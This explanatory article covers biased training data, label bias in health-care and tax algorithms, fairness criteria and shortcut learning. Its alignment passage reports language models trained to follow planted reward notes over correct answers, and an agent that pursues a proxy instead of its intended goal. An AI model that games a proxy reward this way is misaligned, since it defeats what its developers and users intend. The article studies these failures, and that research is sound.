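# Biased training data, learned shortcuts and adversarial debiasing

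## Training loss as a proxy for the intended goal

Lenders, employers and courts use machine learning models to predict how people will behave, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or a defendant will return for trial. The models learn from records that can contain past discrimination, faulty measurements and accidents of collection. A model that fits these records closely may repeat their faults, and it may do so by relying on a person's race or sex, or on something correlated with them. In adversarial debiasing, one technical remedy, engineers train a second model to predict a person's race or sex from what the first model computes, and train the first model to make that prediction fail. Whether this helps depends on how the fault arose.

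### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised learning a developer starts from examples. Each one pairs an input x, such as a loan applicant's income and credit history, with a label y, such as 1 for a loan repaid and 0 for a default. A rule f turns an input into a prediction f(x). A loss function ℓ puts a number on how far the prediction falls from the label, with zero for a perfect match. Training then searches a family of rules for the one with the lowest average loss over the n examples:

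minimise over f: (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation. "Risk" is the expected loss over everyone the rule will ever face, and it is "empirical" because a developer can only compute the average loss on a sample. The most common loss, as Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) write it in *Bias in Machine Learning*, is the squared difference between prediction and label. In a neural network, the family of rules is everything the network can compute as its numerical weights vary, and training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss.

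The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the best possible rule for yes-or-no predictions when both kinds of mistake count equally. For loans, the rule is to predict "repaid" whenever more than half of the people with the same inputs repay. The reason that share is high or low doesn't affect the prediction. If an applicant's sex is among the inputs and makes the estimate more accurate, the best rule uses it.

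### From the goal to the learned rule

People minimize average loss as a means to an intended goal. A court's goal, for example, is to protect the public while jailing few people who await trial. To train a model, someone must replace that goal with a recorded label, which is an outcome stored in a database, typically whether police arrested the person again. A loss function scores predictions against this label, and training produces a learned rule.

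A model trains on a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for the goal its designers have in mind. Much of that goal is lost when it is reduced to one or two measured outcomes. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash et al., 2018) notes that a human decision-maker may also weigh a defendant's well-being or duties as a carer, and that a college has larger aims than the future grades of the students it admits. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers, distinguishes three things that typically differ: what the designer wants (the "ideal specification"), what the designer writes down (the "design specification") and what the system ends up doing (the "revealed specification").

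The choice of training examples matters as much as the choice of loss, and *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) counts both as parts of the proxy. In its driving example, engineers train a car to imitate human drivers. People drift a little left or right on a wide road, and a model can lower its average loss by predicting that drift more accurately. Hazards are so rare that they barely affect the average. A model that is slightly better on open roads and far worse at avoiding a collision can therefore score better on the proxy.

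The same arithmetic applies to groups of people. If a group supplies 5% of the examples, tripling its error rate from 10% to 30% adds one percentage point to the overall error, and a similarly small improvement for everyone else will offset that increase.

### Where the chain breaks

Training loss can fail as a proxy for the intended goal when the labels measure something else. Amazon's engineers built a tool to rate résumés from one to five stars and trained it on the résumés of people the company had already hired. The goal was to find strong candidates. The proxy objective, as Rudner and Toner describe it, was to give high ratings to résumés like those of past hires, and the model marked down phrases such as "women's chess club captain". It is unclear how far Amazon used the tool. The flaw was in the objective, not the fitting. A model with zero loss would have reproduced the company's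 past hiring perfectly, and more data of the same sort would only have made the model match it more closely. An American health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their illness had the same flaw.

The other gap is between the loss and the rule the model learns. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two settings of a model's weights, θ₁ and θ₂, that give rules which both do well on the training data but disagree on new data. The training loss cannot distinguish them, so which one training produces depends on the learning algorithm's tendency to favor some rules over others and on chance, such as the random initial weights. Such cases are not rare, because far more rules fit any finite sample than are best for the whole population, as *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) observes.

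The standard example is classifying photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land, so a model can score well in training by using either the bird or the background. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) call the link between background and label a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but is not part of the task. A model that relies on the background has learned a shortcut, and it fails on a landbird against water. Careful sampling would not remove this link, because waterbirds do live near water. Other links come from how the data was collected, for example when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

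In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) deliberately produced this break between training loss and the intended goal in language models. They further trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on multiple-choice questions in which the note "(Reward: 5)" stood beside the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" beside the others. Every label was correct, so answering the question and following the note fitted the data equally well. When Jia and Wu moved the "5" to a wrong option, the models chose that option on 97 to 100% of items, compared with 12 to 16% for models trained without notes. The effect was just as strong with a nonsense word in place of "Reward".

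With the notes removed, the same models still answered 72 to 78% of questions correctly on average, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the dependence. The dependence was also stronger when the note had been more reliable in training. On a second question set, one model followed a misleading note about 5% of the time if the note had been right in half the training examples, and about 95% of the time if it had always been right. The notes are artificial, and Jia and Wu do not claim that anyone will move them in real use. But the experiment does show that correct labels alone do not determine which rule a model learns.

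Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have names for these failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "goal misspecification" for cases where the goal a developer or user gives a model is an imperfect proxy for the intended one, and "goal misgeneralization" for cases where a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. The usual example of misgeneralization is a video-game agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin, which always lay at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) connects misspecification with the older term "outer misalignment" and misgeneralization with "inner misalignment", and adds that one system can have both.

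Researchers draw the line between a bad proxy and goal misgeneralization in different places. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua count the training data as part of the proxy, so their example of a bad proxy is a cow detector that fails on sand because its training pictures all showed grass. Shah and colleagues would treat a correctly labelled training set as a correct specification and attribute the failure to the learning. They also reserve the term *goal* misgeneralization for models that stay competent in a new setting but pursue the wrong thing, which excludes models that simply break down. Their definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally.

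For biased data, a simpler test is whether correcting every training label by hand would change the model. It would change Amazon's tool, whose labels were the problem, but not the bird classifier, which would need new pictures of landbirds over water.

### Four things called bias

"Biased data" and "biased algorithm" cover several faults, and one thing that is no fault at all.

Sampling bias means that the training examples do not represent the people to whom the model will apply. Mitchell and colleagues describe a case that careful record-keeping cannot fix. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge released that defendant, and a lender sees repayment only on loans it granted, so the data leave out everyone else. Sometimes the cause is neglect. A passport system in New Zealand rejected an Asian man's photograph because it registered his eyes as closed, and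 Hellström and colleagues suggest that its makers may have trained it on too few pictures of Asian men.

Label bias occurs when labels differ systematically from what they are meant to record, and the difference varies by group. For example, if police patrol one group's neighbourhoods more heavily, its members are more likely to be arrested for the same offence. Arrest data will then show more crime in that group, even if both groups offend equally often. People who label data by hand can also introduce label bias through their own prejudices.

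Data can also accurately record an unjust society. Mitchell and colleagues consider a hypothetical case in which crime is measured perfectly. The data would then have no statistical bias, but crime rates would still reflect social conditions and the way the law defines crime. Correcting the labels would not help, because they are already right. The dispute is over how people should use accurate predictions, and Mitchell and colleagues allow that it may have no technical solution.

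Inductive bias is a learning algorithm's preference for some rules over others. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that learning needs it. Infinitely many functions pass through any finite set of points, and most of them only memorise the points. An algorithm has to favour some functions, such as straight lines, to predict anything new. A poor preference can prevent a good fit. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) gives the example of fitting a line y = Ax + B to data that follow y = x², where more data cannot fix the mismatch. If the preference is too weak, the algorithm fits noise. When "bird" and "background" both fit the data, inductive bias determines which one the algorithm learns, and it tends to favour features that are easy to learn.

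### Comparing groups

News reports mostly use "bias" to describe a result, namely that a model treats groups differently. Measuring this requires a few more terms. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which decisions should not improperly depend. Discrimination law lists these attributes for employment, credit and housing. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive. A representation is the vector of numbers that a model computes from an input before making its prediction. It can contain information about a protected attribute even if that attribute was not an input to the model.

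In this hypothetical example, a lender has 100 applicants in each of two groups and also knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, which is unrealistic given sampling bias. Tables that compare decisions with outcomes are called confusion matrices.

| Group and decision | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, approved | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Group 1, rejected | 10 | 40 | 50 |
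| Group 2, approved | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Group 2, rejected | 4 | 64 | 68 |

The base rates are 50% and 20%. The lender is right about 80% of the people in each group. Four common criteria compare the groups in different ways:

| Criterion | What must be equal | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share approved | 50/100 = 50% | 32/100 = 32% |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate: share approved among those who would repay | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
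| Equalized odds | True positive rate, and also false positive rate: share approved among those who would default | 80%, and 10/50 = 20% | 80%, and 16/80 = 20% |
| Calibration by group | Share who would repay among people with the same score | Approved 40/50 = 80%, rejected 10/50 = 20% | Approved 16/32 = 50%, rejected 4/68 ≈ 6% |

This lender meets equal opportunity and equalized odds but fails the other two criteria, including calibration. For example, if it assigns an 80% chance of repayment to everyone it approves and 20% to everyone it rejects, both scores are exactly right in Group 1. In Group 2, only half of the applicants given an 80% score repay.

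*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds to address two problems with demographic parity. First, a lender could satisfy parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates matched. Second, parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. In this example, a perfect predictor would approve 50 people in Group 1 and 20 in Group 2. Equalized odds always permits a perfect predictor, because it lets decisions differ between groups, but only as far as the true outcomes do. Equal opportunity relaxes equalized odds by applying only to people who deserve the good outcome.

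Critics also object to equalized odds. When base rates differ, the most accurate rule generally has unequal error rates, so enforcing equal ones can make predictions worse for some group than necessary. Calibration often requires no special effort, because the score that minimises squared loss is calibrated for every group that the inputs identify. Mathematicians have proved that these criteria cannot all hold at once, except in special cases.

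Every criterion here except demographic parity, which compares only the shares approved, also depends on the "would repay" column being correct. *Classification* warns that equal error rates against an inadequate label do no good. Suppose ten of the 64 rejected applicants recorded as defaulters in Group 2 would have repaid. Group 2 then has 30 good borrowers, of whom the lender approved 16. Its actual true positive rate is 53%, compared with 80% in Group 1, but the recorded figures still show equalized odds.

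## Labels that record past bias

A model can predict its labels almost perfectly and still harm the people it scores if the labels understate what one group needs or deserves. Ordinary accuracy tests don't detect this harm because they use the same labels. The best-documented case comes from American health care, where researchers could compare a commercial algorithm's scores with separate records of how ill the patients were.

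### Medical costs as a label for medical need

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the largest of these tools, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital.

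The algorithm calculates a risk score from a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs. Race is not an input. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualify for the programme, and doctors consider enrolling those above the 55th. The programme is meant to help patients with the greatest medical need, but the algorithm's label is the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

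The algorithm predicted spending about equally well for both groups, so its scores were roughly calibrated by group when cost was the outcome. Black patients with the median score later cost $5,147 a year, and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the health of patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

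The gap arose because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, an average of $1,801 less per year for those with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but poorer patients can still struggle to find transport or take time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to distrust of the health system and to how doctors perceive Black patients. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts these costs accurately will understate Black patients' needs.

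The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how many places Black patients lost as a result. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the Black share of automatic places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase is the simulated effect of closing the health gap, not the result of retraining the algorithm.

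### Changing the label

In a separate experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the same inputs and changed only the label. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
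| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each model did best on its own label, and all three did reasonably well on the others. A developer who looked only at predictive performance could have defended any of them, yet the Black share of the highest-risk group was nearly twice as large under one model as under another.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. With a new label that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that developers needed a better label rather than a new statistical technique for removing the link between inputs and race.

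Human review had corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. If the patients with the worst predicted health in each band had been picked instead, 26.9% would have been Black.

The replacement label also has a weakness, because a chronic illness enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that poor care and barriers to access lead to underdiagnosis in medical data. Counting diagnoses may still understate the needs of patients who see doctors less often.

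Later work found the same sensitivity to label choice in tax enforcement. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which does not record race, audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Much of the gap arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low earners. The IRS's main audit programme for these claimants looks for overclaimed credits. In simulations, choosing audits this way selected Black claimants more often than others, while choosing them to find the most unpaid tax of any kind selected Black claimants less often. The largest sums came from claimants who hid business income, who were disproportionately not Black.

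The labels in the tax case were accurate, since the overclaimed credits were real. The disparity came from a decision to pursue those credits ahead of other unpaid tax. According to Elzayn and colleagues, targeting all unpaid tax would uncover more of it, but each audit would cost more.

When several labels are available, comparing them doesn't have to take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) reports that a tool called AEquity, tested on the health-cost problem, identified the less biased label from a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the data.

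### A worked example

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, including 500 who are qualified. Past assessors judged everyone in A correctly but recorded 300 of B's qualified applicants as unqualified. Nothing in the applications distinguishes those 300 from B's other 200 qualified applicants.

In the model's training records, only 40% of B's strong applicants are labeled "qualified". Because this is less than half, the rule that predicts the labels most accurately rejects all of B. The table compares this rule with selection by merit.

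| Rule | Errors against recorded labels | Accuracy on recorded labels | Errors against true merit | Accuracy on true merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept A's qualified applicants, reject all of B | 200 of 2,000 | 90% | 500 of 2,000 | 75% |
| Accept every qualified applicant | 300 of 2,000 | 85% | 0 of 2,000 | 100% |

Developers usually judge a model on held-out data, which are examples kept out of training. If the same assessors labelled those examples, the discriminatory rule will score five percentage points higher. A larger test set will only make that result more certain, so held-out accuracy cannot reveal label bias. The health-care algorithm passed the same kind of test when its developers compared its predicted costs with actual costs.

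The labels can also make fairness and accuracy appear to conflict. A developer who switched to selection by merit would accept half of each group. Accuracy measured against the labels would fall from 90% to 85%, even though accuracy measured against merit would rise by 25 points.

### Inputs that carry the bias

The model in this example can discriminate only if it can tell the groups apart. Without that information, it would accept all 1,000 strong applicants, because the assessors recorded 700 of them as qualified. Hiding group membership would therefore completely correct the model's bias, which is what adversarial debiasing is meant to do. This works here because the groups are equally qualified and A's correct labels outnumber B's wrong ones.

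Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, measured how much label bias a model picks up through such information. They took 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy and treated the admissions officers' scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as the truth. They then added b points on average to each man's score and subtracted b from each woman's, and trained models on the distorted scores. To measure a model's bias, they rewrote applications to present the applicant as a man or as a woman, and compared the predictions. For a model that fits the distorted scores as well as its inputs allow, they proved that:

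bias = bias when trained on true scores + 2b × d

Here 2b is the gap that the distortion creates between men and women. The factor d measures how much the change of presentation shifts the probability that the applicant is a man, as judged from the model's inputs. It is 0 if the inputs contain no information about sex, in which case the model reproduces none of the gap, and 1 if they identify sex perfectly, in which case the model reproduces all of it. For standard text embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes from a document, d was 0.91. With b at 2.5 points, admitting the top fifth of applicants by predicted score let in almost no women, and the admitted class had lower true scores.

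Isley and colleagues then replaced the embeddings with 396 features that admissions staff considered relevant, such as coursework and work experience. The new models predicted the distorted scores less accurately and the true scores more accurately, so a developer choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the worse model. But when the researchers instead distorted the scores to favour economics, business and engineering graduates, most of them men, the quality of the admitted class still fell, because the 396 features included the applicant's degree subject.

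They also question the usual explanation of Amazon's résumé tool, which is that it learned to penalise the word "women's" from biased hiring records. A model can learn the same penalty from unbiased labels if its inputs leave out something that matters for the job and is correlated with sex.

Policing shows how an input can improve predictions of the label but worsen predictions of the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on offending, that person probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. But heavy policing also makes the person's next arrest more likely. A model that predicts arrests will therefore use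 the neighbourhood to raise the person's score, whereas a model that accurately predicted offending would use it to lower the score.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive from this a general rule that developers should leave out a feature if, with the other features held fixed, it is correlated with the recorded label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. They tested the idea on a synthetic copy of the hospital data by training two models to predict cost, one on 128 measures of current health and the other on 150 features, including past costs and demographics. At every programme size, the model with fewer features selected more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. But extra features generally help when labelling errors are independent random noise.

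### When fairness improves accuracy

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested whether biased labels could explain the trade-off that many researchers had reported between fairness and accuracy. They needed data with both true and biased labels, so they created two datasets. One was entirely simulated. For the other, they took records of Florida defendants whom COMPAS, a commercial tool, had scored for risk, treated the recorded reoffending as the truth, and then added bias to the labels.

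They trained several classifiers, some with a penalty for selecting the two groups at different rates. The fairer classifiers were often less accurate when measured against the biased labels, but more accurate when measured against the true labels. Their advantage on the true labels grew with the amount of label bias.

This result depends on an assumption that Wick and colleagues call "we're all equal", which is that true labels are independent of the protected attribute. The COMPAS data did not satisfy it, so they drew a subsample that did. On test data that broke the assumption, enforcing equal selection rates reduced true accuracy when label bias was small and improved it only when the bias was large enough. The assumption does not guarantee the result, because a classifier that guesses at random also has equal selection rates.

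*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) gives conditions under which a fairness constraint provably recovers the best rule from biased labels. The constraint is equal opportunity, which requires the same acceptance rate among qualified people in both groups. The worked example meets these conditions. Selection by merit accepts all 500 people recorded as qualified in A and all 200 in B, so it satisfies the constraint even on the biased records. The rule that rejects B violates the constraint because it accepts all the people recorded as qualified in A and none in B. A model that rejects all of B could satisfy the constraint only by rejecting all of A too, which would lower its recorded accuracy to 65%. Selection by merit has a recorded accuracy of 85%, the highest of any rule the constraint allows.

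The constraint works because the assessors' errors were random. The 200 people they recorded correctly are a fair sample of B's 500 qualified applicants, so the acceptance rate among the 200 matches the rate among all 500. Equalized odds would fail here because it also requires equal acceptance rates among people recorded as unqualified, and selection by merit accepts none of the 500 in A but 300 of the 800 in B.

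The theorem assumes the following:

- The best possible rule accepts the same share of each group and has the same error rate in both, so the base rates are equal.
- Qualified members of B are mislabelled or missing at random, whatever their other characteristics.
- There is enough data to ignore sampling error, and B is not too large or the true labels too unpredictable. If B is at most a third of the population, for example, it is enough for the best rule to err less than 25% of the time.

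Random mislabelling is a doubtful assumption, because a prejudiced assessor may accept outstanding women and reject borderline ones, or mark down particular activities. The people recorded as qualified would then no longer be a representative sample of qualified people. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the theorem to arbitrary data distributions and families of models, but the result still requires the most accurate classifier to be fair to begin with.

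Whether other remedies work depends on the kind of bias. Demographic parity also leads to selection by merit in the worked example, because half of each group is qualified. But suppose that half of B's qualified applicants were missing from the data instead of mislabelled. Selection by merit would then accept half of A and only a third of the remaining B, which would violate parity. With reweighting, developers could count each of B's 200 recorded successes four times, so that B's recorded base rate matched A's and the model accepted B's strong applicants. Blum and Stangl prove that this works for mislabelling alone but can fail when examples are also missing. However, an experimental study, *How to be fair?* (2024), found that a reweighting method corrected selection bias but not label bias.

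In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone (2025) concludes that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy, because accuracy always depends on the outcome that someone chose to predict. The results above support that conclusion but do not rule out a trade-off in particular cases. Cofone also argues that criteria such as equalized odds cannot conflict with accuracy because they are defined by error rates. This argument is weaker, because two groups can have equal error rates that are both high.

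### What the records cannot settle

All of these results compare recorded labels with true ones, but true labels are rarely available outside simulations. In the worked example, a developer would see only that the assessors recorded 500 people in A and 200 in B as qualified. The records would look the same if the assessors had made no mistakes and strong applications were a poorer guide to merit in B. In that case, rejecting all of B really would be 90% accurate, and accepting its strong applicants would lower accuracy by five points. When base rates truly differ, forcing equal selection rates unavoidably lowers accuracy.

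No analysis of the recorded labels can distinguish these two worlds, so anyone who claims that the labels are biased, or that they are sound, needs other evidence. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare costs with diagnoses and laboratory results. For policing, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle that used surveys and field observation to estimate who was delivering drugs, and found that police arrested Black people who delivered drugs at a higher rate than white people who did. Another study used mobile phone movements to measure speeding, and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even where drivers sped equally often.

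Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting true labels for a small sample when a full set is too expensive. If that isn't possible either, developers can simulate the true outcome under a range of assumptions and check whether their conclusions hold. When the researchers did this with 25,918 felony arrests, the effect of leaving out neighbourhood depended on the assumptions. Leaving it out improved predictions of offending if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record, but worsened predictions if those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

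### Selective labels and feedback

Economists and computer scientists use the term "selective labels problem" for cases where past decisions determine whose outcomes enter the data. A lender, for example, can see when a borrower it approved defaults, but not whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. If its rule wrongly rejects a whole group, the lender's data will therefore contain no outcomes that reveal the mistake.

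Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy on the observed cases can overstate true accuracy, for example if defendants whom judges detained would not have reoffended. They offer two methods. The first assumes that people with the same recorded attributes have the same outcomes on average, whether or not those outcomes were observed. This fails if judges act on something the records omit, such as a defendant's behaviour in court. The second assumes nothing about the missing outcomes and works out what every possible set of them would imply. For some measures of accuracy and fairness, this can show that an algorithm needs replacing because an alternative is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

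Feedback occurs when a model's predictions affect the labels it later learns from. Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a month, and each police patrol makes five arrests. For historical reasons, the first district has six patrols and the second has four, so police make 30 arrests in the first and 20 in the second. A model trained on arrests predicts that 60% of crime will occur in the first district. If the police divide their patrols in that proportion every month, arrests will match the prediction exactly, so the model will look accurate and the imbalance will persist.

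A more aggressive policy would widen the gap. If the police moved one patrol each month to the district with more arrests, the counts would go from 30 and 20 to 35 and 15, then 40 and 10. After four moves, the second district would have no patrols and no recorded crime, although its residents would be offending as often as before.

Random checks can break this loop, because they produce labels that do not depend on the model's predictions. The IRS audits some taxpayers at random to measure compliance with tax law, and Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 of these audits to test what other selection rules would have found. Courts and lenders rarely have such a sample, since they would have to release defendants or grant loans at random to get one.

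## Why training settles on shortcuts, and how retraining weakens them

Even when every label is correct, a model can learn a shortcut, such as classifying a bird by the background of the photo. To weaken the shortcut, researchers change how much each example counts in training or retrain part of the model.

### How a 95% shortcut lowers the loss

Suppose a developer has 1,000 correctly labelled photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. The background matches the bird in 950 of them but not in the other 50. A rule that uses only the background is 95% accurate on average but wrong about all 50 mismatched photographs. A rule that ignores the background and recognises 93% of birds in any setting would be far more useful, but its average accuracy is two percentage points lower.

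Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A model that gives each label 50% has an average loss of 0.69. If it then learns only the background, and gives 95% to whichever label usually goes with that background, its average loss falls by 71%, to 0.20, although it has learned nothing about birds.

The remaining loss creates little pressure to learn more. In each training step, an example pulls the model's score towards the correct label with a strength equal to the probability the model still gives to the wrong label. Matched and mismatched photographs both pull the model towards using the bird, but matched ones also pull it towards using the background, while mismatched ones pull it away from the background.

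| Stage | Pull from matched photographs | Pull from mismatched photographs | Net pull towards the background | Net pull towards the bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475 | 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025 | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| After learning the background | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 | 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 | 0 | 0.095 |

At the start the two pulls are almost equal, so the network begins to rely more on the feature that is easier to learn. Once the network uses the background, the pull towards the bird is 81% weaker. If only 1% of the photographs were mismatched, it would be 96% weaker.

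The remaining loss still produces some updates to the model, so longer training could still teach it about birds. But a large network can also remove that loss by memorising the 50 mismatched photographs individually, which does not help it with new ones.

### Average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds

The standard test for this failure is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Label and background define four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any group.

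Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, in the ordinary way. It classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but only 60.0% on its worst group. The gap was wider on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is the person's sex. There, its accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group. Blond men made up less than 1% of the training images.

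These baselines vary between studies. Later researchers who trained the same network on Waterbirds reported worst-group accuracies of about 73% and 75%. The 97.3% average reflects the training mix, in which mismatched birds are rare. The average is lower on a test set that shows half of each kind of bird on each background.

### Why the shortcut comes first

Neural networks tend to fit their data with simple functions, a tendency called simplicity bias. It often helps, because simple patterns tend to hold on new data, but sometimes the simplest pattern is a shortcut. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) showed mathematically how a small network comes to rely on one.

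Each input in the model is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers, x₁ and x₂, differ and −1 if they are the same. This function, exclusive-or (XOR), is the true signal, like the bird in a photograph. The third number, x₃, is the shortcut, like the background. It equals the label in most examples (the majority) and is the opposite of the label in the remaining share λ (the minority). The other numbers are random noise.

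A network can use x₃ simply by giving it a weight. XOR is harder, because neither x₁ nor x₂ alone carries any information about the label, and no weighted sum of the two works. The sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b would have to be positive in both cases where the numbers differ, which requires a positive b, and negative in both cases where they match, which requires a negative b. The smallest network that computes XOR optimally combines four neurons, one for each combination of x₁ and x₂.

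LaBonte and Muthukumar's network has two layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces a negative result with zero (an operation called ReLU) and multiplies the result by an output weight. The network trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts all the weights in small steps, each on a fresh batch of examples. Training has three phases:

- **Phase Ia** is very short. The starting weights are random, so in some neurons the weight on x₃ has the wrong sign and pushes predictions away from the shortcut. SGD soon reverses these signs.
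- **Phase Ib** is a period of compound growth, in which each step increases the weight on x₃ roughly in proportion to its size. The XOR weights also compound, but with a head start about √d times smaller, because x₃ is useful by itself while x₁ and x₂ are useful only together. By the end of this phase the network's prediction is simply x₃ on nearly every input.
- **Phase II** takes up most of training. The network is now confident and right about the majority, and equally confident and wrong about the minority. Majority examples hardly pull on the weights any more, and minority examples are too rare to make up for it. The weight on x₃ keeps growing, though more slowly, and the XOR weights barely change.

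The theorem applies after the network has trained for about as many steps as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. With high probability, the network's accuracy is at least 1 − d⁻ᶜ on the majority and at most d⁻ᶜ on the minority, where C is a large constant. As d grows, majority accuracy tends to 100% and minority accuracy to 0%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The proof requires an extreme correlation, in which the minority share λ is much smaller than 1/log d and so shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer. The result also covers only a two-layer network trained for a limited time on one artificial task. The Phase I analysis holds for a fixed λ, however, so the shortcut's early lead does not depend on the minority share shrinking towards zero.

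With a fixed λ, the later stages can go differently. The weight on x₃ overshoots the point where the pulls for and against the shortcut balance (as in the table above), then shrinks. In simulations with 100-number inputs and a large enough minority, several neurons learned XOR around step 500, and the network could eventually classify both groups perfectly. The network kept the shortcut in some neurons while others carried the signal, and a larger minority produced more signal neurons.

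How long this takes depends heavily on λ. For a single idealised neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the XOR weight grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ) once the shortcut has settled. Compared with a 5% minority, the weight grows about three times more slowly with a 1% minority and about 20 times more slowly with a 0.1% minority. They have not proved this for a whole network.

A shortcut learned early can keep its influence through the end of training, as Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) show in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. They studied linear networks, which have no step like ReLU, on data in which most examples cluster by the shortcut. Features tied to large clusters are learned faster and also carry more weight in the finished model. The extra weight disappears if the examples within each cluster are nearly identical. In their analysis, the shortcut can still dominate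 when a penalty controls the margin between classes, although earlier work had mainly blamed the tendency of training to widen that margin. Their experiments with ResNet-18, a smaller image network, were consistent with this analysis.

### Reliable features and easy features

In Waterbirds, the bird always determines the label and the background usually matches it, so a model that chose features by reliability would choose the bird. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that affect the choice. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input.

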